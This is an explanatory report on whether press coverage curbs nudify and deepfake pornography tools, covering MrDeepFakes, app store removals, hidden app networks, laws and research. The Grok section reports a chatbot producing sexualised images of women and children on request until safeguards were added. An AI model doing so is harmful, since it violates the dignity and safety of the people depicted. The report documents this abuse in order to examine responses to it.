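Since 2019, operators and technology companies have repeatedly taken down nudify apps, websites and advertisements after reporters asked about them. There is little evidence that fewer people use such tools as a result. A fall in overall use is harder to detect than a removal, because users can switch between tools and nobody counts users across all of them.

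Published accounts also overrepresent successes, because a newsroom has more reason to run a second story when Apple deletes an app that its reporters flagged than when a company ignores them. The known cases therefore show that reporting sometimes works, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### The face-swap site of 2021

In 2021 Henry Ajder, who had led the Deeptrace and Sensity research, found a website that could put a person's face into a pornographic video using a single photograph, and he told MIT Technology Review. Hao (2021), in *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos*, called the site "Y" and used no screenshots or quotations from it, to avoid sending it visitors. The site was still obscure, and a small group of users advised its creator on forums.

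The creator never answered the magazine's questions. On 17 August, after the third attempt to reach him or her, a notice appeared on the homepage saying the site was no longer available to new users. The notice was still up on 12 September, the day before the article came out. The site went offline altogether a day after publication, according to Input's *Activists deplatformed a deepfake porn app, but others remain*. Input's headline credited activists, but its article didn't identify them or explain what they had done. The hosting company may have taken the site down, since Ajder had tried to contact it, or the creator may have given up.

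The timing suggests that the magazine's questions led to the first closure, because the public had not yet heard of the site. Y was a small tool, however. Input reported that it had 6.7 million visitors a month, but Hao had given that figure for a different site, which made fake nudes from photographs and was still running. She also mentioned a newer site that seemed to be attempting the same kind of face-swapping as Y.

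### MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was a website for sharing deepfake pornography, with a forum where people could pay others to make custom videos. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit closed r/deepfakes, and had about 12 million monthly users by late 2023. It shut down in early May 2025. In a closing notice, the operators blamed a "critical service provider" that had stopped working with them, but did not name it.

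Reporters had been pursuing the site's owner for more than a year. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper Algemeen Dagblad contacted the man suspected of running it, and on 7 May 2025 CBC News, Bellingcat and two Danish outlets published an investigation that linked the site to a Canadian hospital pharmacist. The site had closed two or three days earlier, so publication did not cause the closure, but the reporters' earlier inquiries might have, by alarming the operators or the provider. The Take It Down Act, which the US House of Representatives had passed on 28 April, may also have contributed. It bans the publication of non-consensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes.

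The loss of the provider is the best-supported immediate cause, since it is the only one the operators gave. Why the provider left is unknown. The investigation had clearer consequences for the pharmacist. His employer placed him on leave, and Danish and Dutch politicians demanded his extradition.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines the effect on overall use, based on weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 in three other places where people post such material: 4chan's Adult Requests board and two unnamed sites. For each deepfake section, the researchers combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a comparison group whose earlier activity had followed a similar path. They used this group to estimate how many posts there would have been without the House vote and the closure.

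Activity rose above the estimate in most of the sections. The 4chan board received about 3,300 more posts a week than expected, one site's deepfake section about 740 more, and the other site's AI section about 100 more. The same site's sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

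Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that activity had mostly moved elsewhere. That is plausible, but they could not separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure, and on one site the rise began in mid-March, before either event. 4chan had also been down for 11 days in April, and the researchers had too few comparison boards there to reach conventional statistical significance. Better image generators could have increased deepfake posting over the same months even if nobody had moved from MrDeepFakes. The researchers counted posts, not views, so the closure may still have reduced viewing. Their results do make a large drop in posting at these three sites unlikely.

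### App stores and advertisements

Much of the later reporting has concerned Apple's and Google's app stores. Typically, a newsroom or research group sends the companies a list of apps, and they remove many of them. Apple removed three apps after receiving links from 404 Media, a news site that Cole, Joseph Cox and two other former Motherboard journalists founded in 2023. 404 Media took Apple's need for links as a sign that the company could not find the apps itself.

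Reports listed more apps in 2026. In January the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple removed at least 28 such apps that month, according to AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store*. In April Apple removed 15 more and Google removed seven after the Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News shared another list. In June Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that the two companies had removed 43 apps it had flagged.

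These removals made nudify apps somewhat harder to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found them readily when it searched both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

By October, Apple's and Google's app stores blocked searches for "deepnude" and several other obvious words, but more general terms for photo and video editing still led to apps that could undress women in pictures or put them in sexual videos. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 such apps in all. Its researchers opened four accounts in the name of a 13-year-old boy and tested the first 15 apps returned for each of 14 search terms, using AI-generated pictures of women. Apps that Apple and Google later removed from the stores kept working on the test phones.

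The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These figures cover all uses of the apps, including ordinary editing, so they greatly overstate the market for fake nudes. They are also hard to compare with April's total of 483 million downloads and $122 million, because the total includes an app's entire download and revenue history once researchers find that it can make a sexual image. In a working paper, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could make sexual images of real people, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*.

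In November 2026, WIRED reported on a network built to get past Apple's and Google's checks. Investigators had linked more than 400 apps and websites, some of which posed as language tutors, pet photo editors or workout coaches. Gangwar (2026) explained in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that each app contacted a server after installation, which determined whether the user saw the harmless features or a hidden deepfake generator. Arriving from a sexually explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger for the generator. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that their developers had changed the content afterwards.

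Apple removed 19 apps in this case, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The network's total of 400 also includes websites and apps in Google's store, so it doesn't show what share of the apps in Apple's store were removed. Google removed some apps too. The investigation was valuable because it connected advertisements on one company's platform with apps in two other companies' stores, which a reviewer who opened only the app could easily have missed.

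The advertisements have been harder to stop. CBS News found hundreds on Meta's platforms months before Meta sued a company behind a large nudify network. Researchers then counted another 4,215 in the three months after Meta announced new detection technology, according to The Next Web (2026). In an appeal for paying members, Indicator claimed some credit for the lawsuit and for the removal of thousands of advertisements. Indicator's later article, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found 11,336 since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but the advertisements had already reached millions of users.

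### Grok

The clearest fall in the use of a single tool came in January 2026 and involved Grok, a general chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, rather than a dedicated nudify app. Grok could edit pictures directly on the social network X. Around the end of 2025, users began replying to women's photographs with public requests for Grok to undress them or put them in degrading poses. Techdirt recounted that Musk drew more attention to the trend by having Grok put him in a bikini. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cited an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

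After a widespread backlash, xAI restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts asking for changes to women's clothing or appearance between November and 1 April, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. It counted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok no longer seemed to comply. xAI could change Grok for all users at once, whereas DeepNude's creator could not disable the copies already on other people's computers.

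Reporting was only part of the pressure on xAI. Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store, and politicians were objecting. Requests to Grok peaked at the same time as the news coverage, and it is unclear from the figures whether the coverage spread the trend or followed it. Some people who stopped asking Grok may have turned to other tools. Images Grok made in December were still on X in late March.

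| Case | Did reports name the tool? | Who acted | How fast | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, 2019 | Yes | Its creator | About a day after publication | Many clones |
| Face-swap site, 2021 | No | Its creator at first, then possibly its host | Closed to new users before publication, offline a day after | A similar site and a much busier nudify app |
| MrDeepFakes, 2025 | Yes | An unnamed service provider | Over a year after a newspaper contacted the suspected owner | Continued posting on other sites |
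| Grok, January 2026 | Yes | xAI | About two weeks after requests surged | Older images and thousands of new requests |
| Hidden app network, November 2026 | A company behind it | Apple and Google | Partly before the report appeared | An unknown share of over 400 apps and websites |

Whether one person or company could shut a tool down, and had a reason to, predicts its closure better than whether reporters named it. The 2021 site closed without publicity, and MrDeepFakes stayed online through years of it.

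### The size of the market

Traffic estimates show no sign that the market has shrunk. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found 31 sites with almost 21 million combined visits in May 2025. A year later, their colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of growth, because the later study included many more sites, some of them general editing tools without adequate safeguards, and counted visitors instead of visits.

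Puglielli and Craanen also found signs that publicity amplified interest in such apps. In a search of 4chan that reached back to DeepNude's launch, mentions in "deepnude requests" on the Adult Requests board rose rapidly in June 2019 and peaked at 4,705 in the week after Cole's article. In August 2021 a British MP, Maria Miller, called for a ban on another nudify app, and Google searches for it jumped. That app later disappeared, but an identical one replaced it. Mentions and searches can come from critics as well as users, though requests on a board like Adult Requests are a more direct sign of demand. The DeepNude name was still in use in 2025, when one tool's advertisers asked people on X whether they remembered it.

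Much of this activity targets people whom reporters are unlikely to hear about. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from the same 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026 and estimated that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. Among requests, the share was about three-quarters. Their comparison with 4.7% in earlier research exaggerates the change, because that research covered sites centred on celebrities, and MrDeepFakes did not allow other targets. Their automated classifier also labelled only 88 of 100 test images correctly. The result is still consistent with what users of the 2019 Telegram bot said they wanted.

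Fakes of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so the victims may not know about them. Many of the makers used open-source models on their own computers, so there was no app for a store to remove. Cui and colleagues found that one archive supplied nearly all the customised sexual models shared on the board. Hosting sites had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

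### What law and other companies add

Laws can oblige companies to act even without press coverage. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims can complain when a platform misses the deadline. The rule helps people who know that a picture exists and where it is, but it does little about pictures that people make and keep private, and it doesn't ban the tools.

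Some lawmakers have targeted the tools themselves. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who is no defender of xAI's Grok, thought the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. The British government proposed making it a crime to supply nudification tools, with possible prison sentences for executives, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

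Officials can also pressure the companies that a tool depends on to reach users. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google, accusing them of profiting from nudify apps through in-app purchases. His office had identified eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to PCWPlus' *Az Apple végre törli a vetkőztető appokat*. Digital Trends' *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* reported that Apple removed several and warned other developers that they could face permanent removal. Journalists' lists had produced similar immediate results, but Chiu's letters carried a legal threat.

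Apple also changed its rules in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. It explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and tightened its rule against hidden features. The timing suggests that the inquiry at least hastened the announcement, though Chiu's letters and months of earlier reports probably contributed. The ban covers every app in the store, not just those reporters identify, but Apple still has to find the apps that break it. WIRED's report on the hidden network appeared about two weeks later.

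*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that support this abuse, including app stores, search engines, advertising platforms, code hosts and payment processors. It argues that removing one model or app at a time lets another take its place, and that campaigners and lawmakers need to consider how these services depend on each other. On payments, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nudify sites that displayed familiar card logos but sent the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the sites and cut them off.
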